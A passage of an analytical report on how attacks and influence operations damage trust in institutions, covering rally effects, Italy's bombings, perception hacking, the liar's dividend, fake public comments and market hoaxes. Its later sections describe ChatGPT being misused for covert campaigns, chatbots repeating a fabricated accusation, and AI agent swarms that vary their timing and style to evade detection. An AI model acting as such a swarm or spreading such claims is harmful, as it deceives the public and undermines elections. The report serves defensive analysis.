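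By the same arithmetic, a failed attack could help the institution. If the strong institution stops an attempt, which happens with probability 0.9 under good faith and 0.5 under bad faith, belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.88. After one successful attack, three stopped attempts would bring belief from 0.44 back above 0.8. L in the earlier decision rule would then be negative, but only if people believe that the attempt was real and that the institution stopped it, and the people who most need persuading are the least likely to believe either.

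### Losing faith in honesty or in ability

So far, only belief in good faith has changed, because people were already certain how strong the institution was. Usually they are unsure about both. Suppose they think there is a 0.7 chance that the institution is strong, regardless of whether it acts in good faith. With the same attack probabilities, a successful attack lowers their belief in its good faith from 0.8 to about 0.60 and their belief in its strength from 0.7 to 0.5.

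Suppose auditors then prove that the institution was weak all along because it had no money for proper security. Belief in its strength falls to zero, but belief in its good faith climbs back to 0.76. The weakness makes the attack less surprising, so there is less reason to suspect bad faith. An honest institution may therefore have to choose between looking incompetent and looking dishonest, and officials who insist that their defences were excellent unintentionally make dishonesty seem more likely.

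The two kinds of lost trust also need different repairs. New equipment and better staff can restore belief in an institution's competence, but they don't reassure someone who thinks it was complicit in the attack, and may even make the next failure look more suspicious.

### Rallying round the government

In the model, a successful attack can't raise trust as long as honest institutions suffer fewer such attacks than dishonest ones. But real people sometimes respond to an attack by supporting their leaders more. Political scientists call this rallying round the flag, and usually explain it as an emotional reaction to a threat rather than a judgement of the government's performance.

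*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) is the best summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of 1,733 estimates from 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. The average correlation between terrorism and rallying, which includes trust in leaders and attachment to the nation, was 0.09. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Terrorism correlated slightly more strongly with hostility to outgroups (0.126) and conservative attitudes (0.131).

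Even 0.09 probably overstates the effect in most countries. The average was 0.155 in American studies, 0.053 in studies from most other countries and 0.004, essentially zero, in Israel. Studies of the September 11 attacks averaged 0.224, and the rest averaged 0.061. Godefroidt also found signs of publication bias in the rally studies, which usually inflates an average. Only seven of the 326 studies came from outside the West. Much of the measured effect seems to reflect how Americans felt about President Bush in the autumn of 2001 rather than a general pattern in public opinion.

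Reactions may also have changed since then. Some researchers think Western publics have become desensitised to Islamist terrorism. *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, by Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, tests this hypothesis using more than 170 earlier studies.

Correlations like these combine many kinds of study, including some that only survey worried people about their politics. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Nägel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) has a cleaner design. It uses eight deadly jihadist attacks that happened in France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Russia during interviewing for the European Social Survey, and compares people interviewed before each attack with similar people interviewed after it. Respondents rated their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10.

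Across the eight attacks, none of the average changes in trust was statistically distinguishable from zero. Trust in parliament came closest, with a rise of about 0.14 points. But the effects differed a great deal between attacks. Trust rose after the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and the researchers think outliers like this one account for much of the earlier European evidence for rallying. After a 2011 bombing in Moscow, trust in the police and the legal system fell.

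Russians may already have doubted their police, which would explain Moscow under the model. But an attack in Chechnya in 2008 had no detectable effect on Russians' trust, and one case is too few to settle the question. It is safer not to assume by default that trust will either rally or collapse after an attack.

The main analysis by Nägel and colleagues covers only attacks that killed at least one civilian, so it leaves out a failed attack in Stockholm in 2010. That rule is sensible for their question, but it creates the most annoying gap for threat modelling, because the results provide almost no evidence about attacks that visibly fail.

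### Cyberattacks and public confidence

Cyberattacks might rally people around their government less than bombs do, because the public often doesn't know who the enemy is and can't judge whether the government could have stopped the attack. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi (2017, *Cyberterrorism*) ran three studies between 2013 and 2016, in which they showed video clips of simulated attacks to 1,124, 909 and 592 people. Viewers felt more stress and anxiety, reassessed their confidence in public institutions and supported more forceful government policies. They reacted this way whether the simulated attack killed people or caused only economic loss.

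A research group has since run dozens of such experiments, with about 10,000 respondents in the United States, England, Israel and Germany. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes the group's conclusion that an attack can reduce trust in government even when it does no measurable damage. That finding is closer to what an analyst needs to know about visible failures. But people who have just watched a frightening clip in a study may react more strongly than people who half-hear about an attack on the radio.

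Gomez and Shandler got around this problem by studying a real attack. In September 2020, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disabled thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another city, where she died soon afterwards. About three weeks after the attack, the researchers surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state and asked them to pick out the real events from a list that included invented ones. They then matched people who knew about the attack with similar people who didn't, which left 595 people to compare.

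People who knew about the attack had about 0.2 points less confidence in the government on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.37). They also felt more anger and dread. Anger tended to go with more confidence in the government and dread with less, so the researchers concluded that confidence fell because the effect of dread outweighed that of anger.

Their own figures don't really support that explanation. Each extra point of dread went with a bigger change in confidence than each extra point of anger, but knowing about the attack raised anger much more than dread. Multiplying the two steps gives a gain of about 0.07 points through anger and a loss of about 0.06 through dread. These almost cancel out, so nearly all of the 0.2-point fall must have come about in some other way. People who follow the news closely may also have had less confidence to begin with, which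 can't be ruled out because nobody surveyed them before the attack.

The survey asked how confident people were that the government could prevent future cyberattacks. This measures trust in the government's competence, which one would expect an attack by outsiders to damage. The drop doesn't show that anyone thought the government was dishonest, but it does suggest that hearing about an attack can by itself lower confidence. That is why perception hacking (making people believe that hacking is widespread when it is small or absent) is worth an attacker's time.

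People who knew more details of the attack felt less dread. Gomez and Shandler infer that leaders should release more information once an attack is public. This seems plausible, although calmer people may also be more willing to read the details.

Researchers sometimes measure support for government powers instead of trust. This support shouldn't be read as trust, because someone can want the police to have more powers after an attack while trusting them less than before. For example, *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* compares cyber and conventional terrorism in a virtual-reality experiment. Among people who felt that the country faced little threat, conventional attacks produced more support for surveillance than cyberattacks did, but the gap shrank as perceived threat increased.

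### Italy's strategy of tension

In most of these cases, the public could see the government as a victim or at worst as a failure, but Italians had reason to suspect something worse. On 12 December 1969, a bomb in a bank on Piazza Fontana in Milan killed 17 people, and police blamed anarchists. Three days after the bombing, one of the suspects, the railway worker Giuseppe Pinelli, fell to his death from a window of Milan's police headquarters during questioning. Another suspect, Pietro Valpreda, spent about three years in jail and was later acquitted.

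Investigators eventually traced the bombing to neo-fascists, and courts convicted two military intelligence officers of helping obstruct the inquiry. In 2005, Italy's highest court concluded that two neo-fascists were responsible, but prosecutors couldn't try them again because earlier courts had acquitted them. Similar suspicions followed the 1980 bombing of Bologna's railway station, which killed 85 people. Courts convicted neo-fascists of that attack and two more intelligence officers of laying a false trail.

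Many Italians came to believe in a "strategy of tension", in which the far right and its allies inside the state used bombings to frighten the country into accepting a more authoritarian government. How far up the complicity went is still disputed. But once people know that some officers protected bombers, "they let it happen" no longer seems far-fetched, and people treat every lost file or collapsed trial as further evidence for it. A reputation for capable secret services makes this worse, because people assume that capable services could have stopped the attack. Strong moderates make good targets for the same reason.

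The suspicion lasted far longer than the bombing campaign. The cover-ups probably did more lasting harm to trust than the bombs alone would have, though nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the cover-ups from that of corruption, the Mafia and short-lived governments. Some of the distrust was deserved. If the theory is right, the people behind the bombings wanted a stronger state but gave citizens better reasons to doubt it.

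### Do attackers really think like this?

Kydd and Walter assume that terrorist organisations choose their attacks for the effect on an audience. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that many don't behave as if they had consistent political aims. Their demands change, they turn down compromises, and groups with the same stated cause often fight each other. Many attacks go unclaimed, which makes it hard for a government to know whom to concede to. Abrahms thinks people join and stay in these groups largely because they want to belong.

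Attackers and the organisations that send them can want different things. Kydd and Walter quote a Hamas bomber whose bomb didn't go off, and who described his mission as "the sweetest" form of jihad, but they argue that the leaders who sent such volunteers had political goals. Attracting members can also be part of a strategy. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* describes groups that use terrorism to provoke a government because the backlash brings them recruits and shelter, which make them strong enough to take what they want by force. Although an unclaimed attack is a poor way to extract a concession, it can be effective at making two sides suspect each other.

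There is some evidence that strategy affects what groups do. In *Calibrated Killing* (2024), Mihell-Hale studied ten groups, two for each of the five strategies, using a database of attacks and the groups' own documents. He found that strategy influenced how many people the groups tried to kill, which targets they chose and which weapons they used. But he picked the groups as typical users of each strategy, so we can't use his results to estimate how many groups have a strategy at all.

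Stated goals are a weaker guide. *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024) compares rebel groups in civil wars between 1970 and 2013 and finds that those who wanted to change the state's ideology, or to shift power between ethnic or religious groups, used more terrorism. Rebels who wanted independence used no more than those who only wanted autonomy.

Abrahms's objection seems strong enough that an analyst shouldn't rely on a group's manifesto alone to predict when or where it will attack. The objection matters much less for predicting the damage, because the public reacts to what it sees and whom it blames.

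### What to ask about a target

The analyst should first ask who will be blamed. Voters may blame the election office from the earlier examples, the company that runs its website or the party that is ahead, even though the office might assume they will blame whoever defaced its results page. The analyst should answer the question both for the first few hours, when nobody knows who did it, and for the period after investigators have reported. In Milan, the police named the wrong people early and suffered the consequences for years.

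The damage also depends on what voters blame the office for. They may think that it failed to stop the attack, or that it allowed the attack or took part in it. A useful test is to ask how surprising the same event would be at an honest, well-run election office. If websites like this one go down all the time, an outage should barely change voters' belief in the office's honesty. But a minor incident could do a lot of harm if the office has promised that its systems are impossible to break into, or if the director's brother is a candidate.

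Then the analyst needs to know who already doubts the office, and how much. Voters who are sure that the last election was stolen have little trust left to lose, so the analyst should look for those who still accept results but have started to doubt them, perhaps because their side lost narrowly last time. The office should survey voters before polling day, since afterwards it won't be able to tell who lost trust because of the attack and who never had any.

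## Learning from influence operations that target trust

People who run influence operations try to change what the public believes by deceiving it about who is speaking or what has happened. Unlike a bomber or a hacker, they don't have to attack something first. Only some of them want to lower trust in institutions, so an analyst needs to sort these operations by aim before drawing lessons from them.

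### Three aims that need different models

Many operators want to promote a view. OpenAI's *Data Center Bandwagon* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who posed as Americans from varied backgrounds and generated posts criticising US data centres. They succeed if more Americans turn against data centres. Other operators want to damage one person, for example with a fake video that accuses a candidate of misconduct. Others want people to doubt every source, including the officials who count votes and the reporters who check on them.

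These aims need different threat models mainly because exposure affects each of them differently.

| Aim | The operator succeeds when | If someone exposes the operation | What a defender should monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a view | People adopt the view | The operator usually loses, because readers discount the message | Support for the view |
| Damage one person | People believe the accusation | The operator mostly loses, though some suspicion may stick | Opinion of that person |
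| Make people doubt all sources | People stop relying on sources that deserve it | The operator may still gain, because people learn that fakes are around | Reliance on accurate sources |

In the earlier decision rule, L is the value of a visible failure. It is probably around zero or below for someone promoting a view, so a defender can treat that person much like a thief and try to catch and expose them. L may be well above zero for someone spreading general doubt.

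Operators often mix aims. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers and US government investigators broadly agree that Russia's 2016 social media campaign tried to help Donald Trump. US government reports also concluded that the campaign tried to undermine American democracy by polarising voters. An analyst who models only the first aim will count the campaign as a failure if it changed no votes, even if it achieved the second.

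### How DISARM codes objectives

DISARM is a shared vocabulary for describing influence operations. Each technique has a code, so analysts in different countries can count techniques in the same way. The DISARM Foundation, which maintains the vocabulary, says the bodies that endorse its use include the European Union's cybersecurity agency and diplomatic service. The foundation's list of countermeasures, the *DISARM Blue framework*, has sixteen stages, including planning a strategy, developing content, establishing legitimacy and assessing effectiveness.

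The operator's aim belongs to the stage called "Plan Objectives". One code in that stage is T0135, "Undermine", which DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0135* defines as "Weaken, debilitate, or subvert a target or their actions." An operator might do this by disparaging an opponent, sabotaging their systems, compromising their relationships, impairing their capability or thwarting their efforts. DISARM Project's *Techniques* lists a very different code in the same stage, for organising citizens around pro-state messages.

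DISARM therefore lets analysts record intent explicitly, which AI developers' descriptions of attackers mostly don't. But "Undermine" (T0135) is too broad to identify an attacker who wants to destroy trust. It could cover both a smear against one candidate and a campaign to make voters doubt the count, although defenders would need to monitor different things for each. Compromising an opponent's relationships comes closest to an attack on trust, if an election office counts as having a relationship with its voters.

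An analyst who uses the code "Undermine" should add whose trust the operator wants to lower and in what, as in "Undermine: losing party's voters, accuracy of the count." The entry also needs evidence, because outsiders rarely see an operator's plans and usually have to infer them from the posts.

### Boasting about an operation that barely exists

In the last hours of the 2018 US midterm campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency claimed to be running thousands of fake accounts that could sway results across the country. The agency, which had close links to the Russian government, had also run the 2016 influence campaign. It set up a website with a countdown to the election and offered as proof nearly a hundred Instagram accounts that it had recently created. The University of Southern California (USC, 2021) quotes Facebook's later assessment that the accounts "were an attempt to create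 the perception of influence", a tactic Facebook calls perception hacking.

Facebook disclosed another case shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* reports that the company removed three deceptive networks and linked one, from Iran, to a perception hack. Intelligence officials had said the week before that Iranian operators were emailing Americans, claiming to have hacked the election. The emails used voter registration records that were already public, but voters who didn't know that could easily have taken them as proof of a break-in. The same people then tried to spread their claims on Facebook. The other two networks, one run from Mexico and Venezuela and one from Myanmar, were more conventional.

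A boast about an influence operation can work even when the operation is tiny, because the number of people who hear the boast hardly depends on the operation's size. In an invented example, 100 fake accounts each reach 500 people and persuade 1% of them, which changes 500 minds. Changing 50,000 minds this way would take 10,000 accounts, and the platforms might find them all. If news coverage carries a boast to five million people and 1% of them start to doubt the election, the operator also changes 50,000 minds, whether they have 100 accounts or none.

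The audience can't easily check the claim either. Covert accounts are meant to be hard to find, so failing to find them proves little, and the hundred accounts on display look like a sample of a larger group. The agency's real campaign two years earlier also made its claim more believable. Facebook's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, wrote in 2020 that such operators play on "our collective expectation of wide-spread interference".

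A careful listener should be suspicious of any boast like this, since an operator who could really sway an election would have good reason to keep quiet until it was over. Suppose a listener starts by giving a 20% chance that an operator has real power, and thinks that powerful operators boast 10% of the time and powerless ones 50%. On hearing the boast, the listener should lower that chance to about 5%:

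(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 0.05

But someone who thinks that successful hackers love to show off might swap the 10% and the 50%. That person's estimate would rise from 20% to about 56%. All these figures are invented, but they show that the same boast can reassure one person and alarm another, depending on how each thinks attackers behave.

The two real cases are better evidence of what attackers try than of what happens to trust, because neither comes with a measurement of voters' beliefs before and after. Gleicher argued that operators exaggerate because platforms and governments have become better at catching them, an explanation that also reflects well on Facebook. He may be right, but exaggerating also takes little effort, so it would appeal to operators even if the platforms caught nobody.

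### The liar's dividend

If people expect fakes, a guilty person can try to escape blame by calling real evidence fake. Researchers call the advantage this gives the guilty person the liar's dividend. The beneficiary is usually a politician rather than whoever made the fakes, but the tactic matters to institutions because courts, election offices and reporters depend on people accepting genuine evidence.

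*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that looked for the effect in 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a story about one of four real politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or dismissed the story as misinformation. Some replies played on how hard it is to know what is true, and others attacked political opponents and appealed to supporters. The researchers invented the replies and told participants so at the end.

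Both replies worked against written stories. Across the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read a story with no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. The claims also gained the politician some support from voters in the other party.

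The dividend mostly did not appear when participants watched the scandal on video. The researchers tested each reply twice against video, and only one of the four tests found a gain. That gain was 0.14 standard deviations, for the attack on opponents, in an experiment held just after the 2022 midterm elections, when people may have felt unusually partisan. Video may be harder to deny because people believe what they see. The wording could also explain part of the difference. In the video versions, the politicians alleged that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than calling a written story untrue.

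Trust in the media didn't fall either, compared with when the politician stayed silent. It may already have been too low to fall much, since only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media. In the remaining experiment, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. The researchers suggest that an apology may raise trust in the media by confirming that the reporters were right.

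That experiment also included a plain denial. If the spread of fakes has made lying easier, a politician should gain more by calling a story fake than by just denying it. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.167). Politicians may be getting the same benefit they have always got from denials, although fakes may also have made plain denials more effective.

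None of the experiments varied how many fakes people had come across. So they show that lying about evidence can benefit the liar, but they can't show that the benefit grows when an attacker spreads more fakes. This is a serious gap, because an analyst would need to show that to blame an attacker for the liar's dividend.

The results for video may also be out of date. The last experiments took place in November 2022, and video generators have become far better and more familiar since then. Even between the first experiment and the fourth, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. An election office that plans to answer accusations with camera footage of the count shouldn't assume the footage will settle them. But a summary of the same research mentions a further experiment in which Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's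 gains.

### Flooding the channels through which institutions hear the public

Influence operators can also corrupt what institutions hear from the public. US federal agencies have to consider public comments when they write regulations. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

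Both supporters and opponents of net neutrality were behind fake comments sent to the FCC. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* describes a campaign, paid for by the broadband industry, in which at least 8.5 million comments impersonated real people. The industry hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses. More than 9.3 million other fake comments supported net neutrality under fictional names. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), one college student submitted 7.7 million comments, and investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud committed for them.

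The industry wanted the rules gone and the student presumably wanted to keep them, and neither seems to have wanted to destroy trust. But together they submitted so many fake comments that only about four million of the 22 million the commission received were genuine. Someone who had written a genuine comment could reasonably wonder whether anybody would read it. An attacker who wanted to destroy trust could do the same damage on purpose, and wouldn't care which side the fake comments took.

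Officials stop believing that the messages they receive come from the public, and the public stops believing that officials listen. A threat model based only on public opinion would miss the officials' loss of trust. The public's loss of trust is partly deserved, because an agency that can't tell millions of invented people from real ones isn't listening well.

Investigators caught the 2017 fraud because it was fairly crude. Schneier (2021) warned that AI would make it possible to produce convincing comments on the same scale. A 2025 case in Southern California looked like an example. The region's air regulator received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules to phase down gas heaters, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

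In an article that Government Technology reprinted, the *Los Angeles Times* traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform, and reported that AI had generated many of them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* recounts that the company's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The case is therefore safer to treat as a suspected flood that may or may not have involved AI.

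We can learn more from the regulator's attempt to check the comments than from the argument about software. Staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the comments. Five replied, of whom two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. They probably weren't, since people who have just learned that a stranger used their name have a stronger reason to reply. About 100 replies from a random sample would have narrowed the range to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate.

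Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and discovered that the supposed senders hadn't written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that opposed air-quality rules. Impersonating people this way takes only a list of names and a way to send messages, so AI mainly removes the repeated wording that would have given the sender away.

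Honest people can also flood a channel. Planning Magazine mentions a British AI service that takes a citizen's objection to housing projects and sends it to every project under review. The users are real and do object, so they haven't deceived anyone and don't belong in the threat model. But a planning office may find their messages just as hard to handle as fake ones, and if it responds by ignoring all comments that look automated, it will ignore real residents.

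### What AI had changed by late 2026

AI has made influence operations cheaper to run and given falsehoods a new way to spread. But the best-documented cases of 2026 were attempts to promote a view or damage a person, so anyone modelling attacks on institutional trust has to reason from them by analogy.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate cases. The company banned a group of ChatGPT users in Russia who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website listed distinguished experts and hosted a large collection of research and an index of national sovereignty flattering to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three of the experts, all current or former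 members of the council, had never heard of the institute.

The operators used AI for surprisingly little of the work. They used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts and replies, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's models didn't write the articles on the website. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The posts got few views, although related channels on the messaging service Telegram typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI found the rest of the operation through the operators' use of ChatGPT.

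The institute rejects the allegations, The Jerusalem Post reported. OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. If OpenAI is right, the operators aimed to promote Russia's view of the world and needed readers to keep trusting scholars and research institutes. They could still have damaged that trust as a by-product, because a reader who learns of the deception may be slower to believe the next unfamiliar institute, including an honest one.

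The attack on James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, had a narrower aim. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, an X account posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers.

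By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to users. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it. The Council's Jessica Brandt blames a data void, a period in which a new claim has spread but nobody has yet published a reliable account of it. The attackers may not have been targeting chatbots. But a person who ignores a claim in a stranger's post may well believe it when it comes as an answer to their question.

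Talarico's attackers needed voters to believe one specific lie, so a prompt and convincing correction would deny them most of what they wanted. An attacker who wanted people to doubt all sources could benefit from the correction too, because voters would learn from it that a video and three AI products had misled them. Voters would then have good reason to trust chatbots less, but no reason to lose trust in the election office or in newspapers that had reported the matter correctly.

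*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the most detailed forecast of how AI could be used against institutions. The paper defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt as people respond. The agents work across several platforms with little human supervision. They are harder to catch if they post at different times and in different styles, because older detection systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

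Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm might spread small, growing doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices. A few thousand invented neighbours could make a rare suspicion look common, and people tend to adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. Once enough people doubted the procedures, they might accept a postponed election or a refusal to recognise certified results.

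This attacker could gain from staying hidden or from being caught. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some attackers may welcome exposure, because news of a swarm can cause as much confusion as the swarm itself. People would suspect each other of being bots, and anyone could dismiss a real critic as one. An institution under attack would also be tempted to dismiss real critics this way, particularly since genuine protest often comes in sudden bursts that look coordinated.

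Schroeder and colleagues expect the harm to depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. They also mention trends that could reduce it, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on outlets that verify their reporting. The technical components of a swarm already exist, but we can only guess how many people would change their minds about a court or an election office because of one.

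### Small effects on votes and unknown effects on trust

The best evidence from 2016 suggests that people can easily overestimate what fake accounts achieve. Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the campaign. The survey company asked these users about their politics in April and again just before the election, then found out how they had voted.

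1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Those who saw the most were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, how polarised they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They estimated that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That still leaves room for small effects, and the liar's dividend was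 only about that size. The study also wasn't an experiment, so another factor could be hiding an effect.

These results should make analysts sceptical of anyone who measures influence by counting fake accounts or views. But they don't show what the campaign did to trust. The study didn't measure whether voters believed the count was honest, and a voter can stop believing that while still supporting the same candidate from April to November. Eady and colleagues warn against concluding that the wider Russian campaign had no effect on faith in American elections.

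They also warn that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes. A study that compares exposed people with unexposed people is badly suited to detecting this effect. As a hypothetical example, if trust in elections fell from 70% to 65% in both groups after months of news about Russian interference, the campaign would have lowered trust by five points, but the comparison would show no difference. The last survey also came too early to detect most of the reaction. Twitter and Facebook did not publish their estimates of how many people could have seen the posts until after the election, when congressional hearings led them to do so.

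None of this is evidence that trust fell because of the campaign. Appel and colleagues did ask about the legitimacy of the election in their study of deceptive networks in 2020, but they couldn't settle the question either. If analysts treat every null result on votes as a sign that the real damage happened somewhere harder to measure, they risk making the threat impossible to disprove. Anyone who warns that an operation has destroyed trust should be able to describe a result that would change their mind.

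One reasonable test would be to tell a random half of a large group about an operation investigators have exposed, then ask everyone a few weeks later whether they would accept a certified result that went against their side. If the two halves give the same answers, news of that operation probably does little harm, and L for a similar attack is close to zero whatever the attacker believes.

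## Learning from hoaxes and rumours in markets and banks

Share prices and bank withdrawals can respond to a false story within minutes, so they reflect changes in belief much faster than surveys of voters do. But a trader who sells after reading a false headline may still trust the stock market completely, so the price change shows that people believed a lie without showing that they lost trust in an institution. Bank withdrawals matter more, because enough of them can make a bank fail even if it was sound when the rumour started.

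### Why market surveillance looks for a trade

Exchanges and financial regulators look for manipulation mainly by monitoring trades. Their software flags unusual buying or selling, particularly just before news that moves a price. Investigators then find out who placed the orders and whether those people were connected to the news. This works well against someone who spreads a falsehood to make money, because the profit comes from the trade and the trading account has a name on it.

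A case from November 2026 fits the usual pattern. According to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026), Christopher Woolcott admitted creating fake documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a bogus bid for Touchstone Exploration. He owned nearly £70,000 of the company's shares and hoped to double their value. AI helped with the forgery, but the motive was financial gain, as in older hoaxes. A false takeover bid also makes the company's shareholders obvious suspects.

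If the liar never trades, there is no such group. The surveillance team will still see the price move, but the orders will come from people who believed the story or guessed that it was false and bought cheaply. Investigators then have to trace the message itself. In the decision rule from earlier in the report, this attacker gives up the trading profit in exchange for a lower chance of being caught (q). Price surveillance would also miss a hoax that doesn't move prices but makes investors doubt the next genuine announcement.

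### The Whitehaven Coal hoax

On 7 January 2013, the Australian environmental activist Jonathan Moylan issued a false press release in the name of ANZ, a large bank, claiming that it had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan for Whitehaven Coal's Maules Creek mine on environmental grounds. Several news agencies reported it. According to New Matilda's *How the Whitehaven Coal Hoaxer Escaped Jail Time* (2014), Whitehaven's share price fell from A$3.515 to A$3.21 in 23 minutes, which took A$314 million off the company's value. The price was back to A$3.50 by the end of the day, less than half a per cent below its starting price.

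The A$314 million is a paper loss, calculated by multiplying the fall in the share price by the number of shares. Most shareholders didn't sell that morning and lost almost nothing. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at the bottom received A$290 less than they would have at the close, and the buyer gained the same amount. But World Coal's *Suspended sentence for anti-coal activist* quotes the judge, Justice Davies, as finding that some investors lost money or their whole investment in Whitehaven.

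Moylan pleaded guilty under section 1041E of Australia's Corporations Act, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison and a fine of A$765,000. The Guardian's *Jonathan Moylan* (2014) reported that the prosecutor told the court he would not press for jail. Justice Davies accepted that Moylan had wanted to draw attention to ANZ's investment and had not sought a profit. According to Green Left's *Coal prank activist Jono Moylan avoids jail* (2014), the judge noted that people charged under the Act have usually acted for "personal gain". The judge sentenced Moylan to one year and eight months but released him immediately on a two-year good behaviour bond, with A$1,000 as security.

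Caruana's *Moylan walks free for Whitehaven hoax* reports that Cathie Armour, a commissioner at Australia's financial regulator, responded to the sentence by stressing the importance of confidence in the markets. A regulator has good reason to worry about confidence, but nothing in the case shows that Moylan wanted people to distrust the stock market. His hoax depended on journalists trusting a bank's press release and investors trusting the journalists.

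### The hijacked AP account

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*, the post appeared at 1:07 pm, and the Dow Jones index dropped by almost 150 points before roughly recovering by 1:13 pm. Newsday carried an estimate that the post briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. All the major indexes ended the day higher. Some traders attributed both the fall and the rebound to automated trading.

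A group called the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility for the fake AP tweet. The Los Angeles Times' *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad 'army'* (2013) reported that the group boasted on its website of causing "some chaos" and a fall in some American stocks. But a source for the group told the Russian broadcaster RT, in remarks Modi quotes, that the post expressed outrage at the American media and had achieved its objectives because media companies' shares fell for a while.

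Both statements came after the market had moved, when the hackers could claim they had planned any result. The group had previously hijacked accounts belonging to National Public Radio and the BBC, which would not be an obvious way to attack a stock market. I think it wanted to embarrass Western news organisations and the market crash was a bonus. That could still be an attack on trust in the press, but nobody seems to have measured whether people trusted AP less afterwards.

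Neither case proves an intent to destroy trust in markets, and prices recovered quickly in both, largely because the lies were easy to check. ANZ could say within minutes whether it had withdrawn a loan, and reporters at the White House could see that the building was still standing. A false claim about hidden losses in a bank's loan book would be much harder to disprove before the close of trading.

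The size of a price swing is also a poor guide to motive. On 7 April 2025, a false report that the White House was considering a pause in tariffs spread from social media to CNBC and Reuters. Stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, according to Michigan Public (2025). The swing was far larger than the one after the AP hijack, even though the false report may have started as a simple mistake. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon moved the S&P 500 by only about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market.

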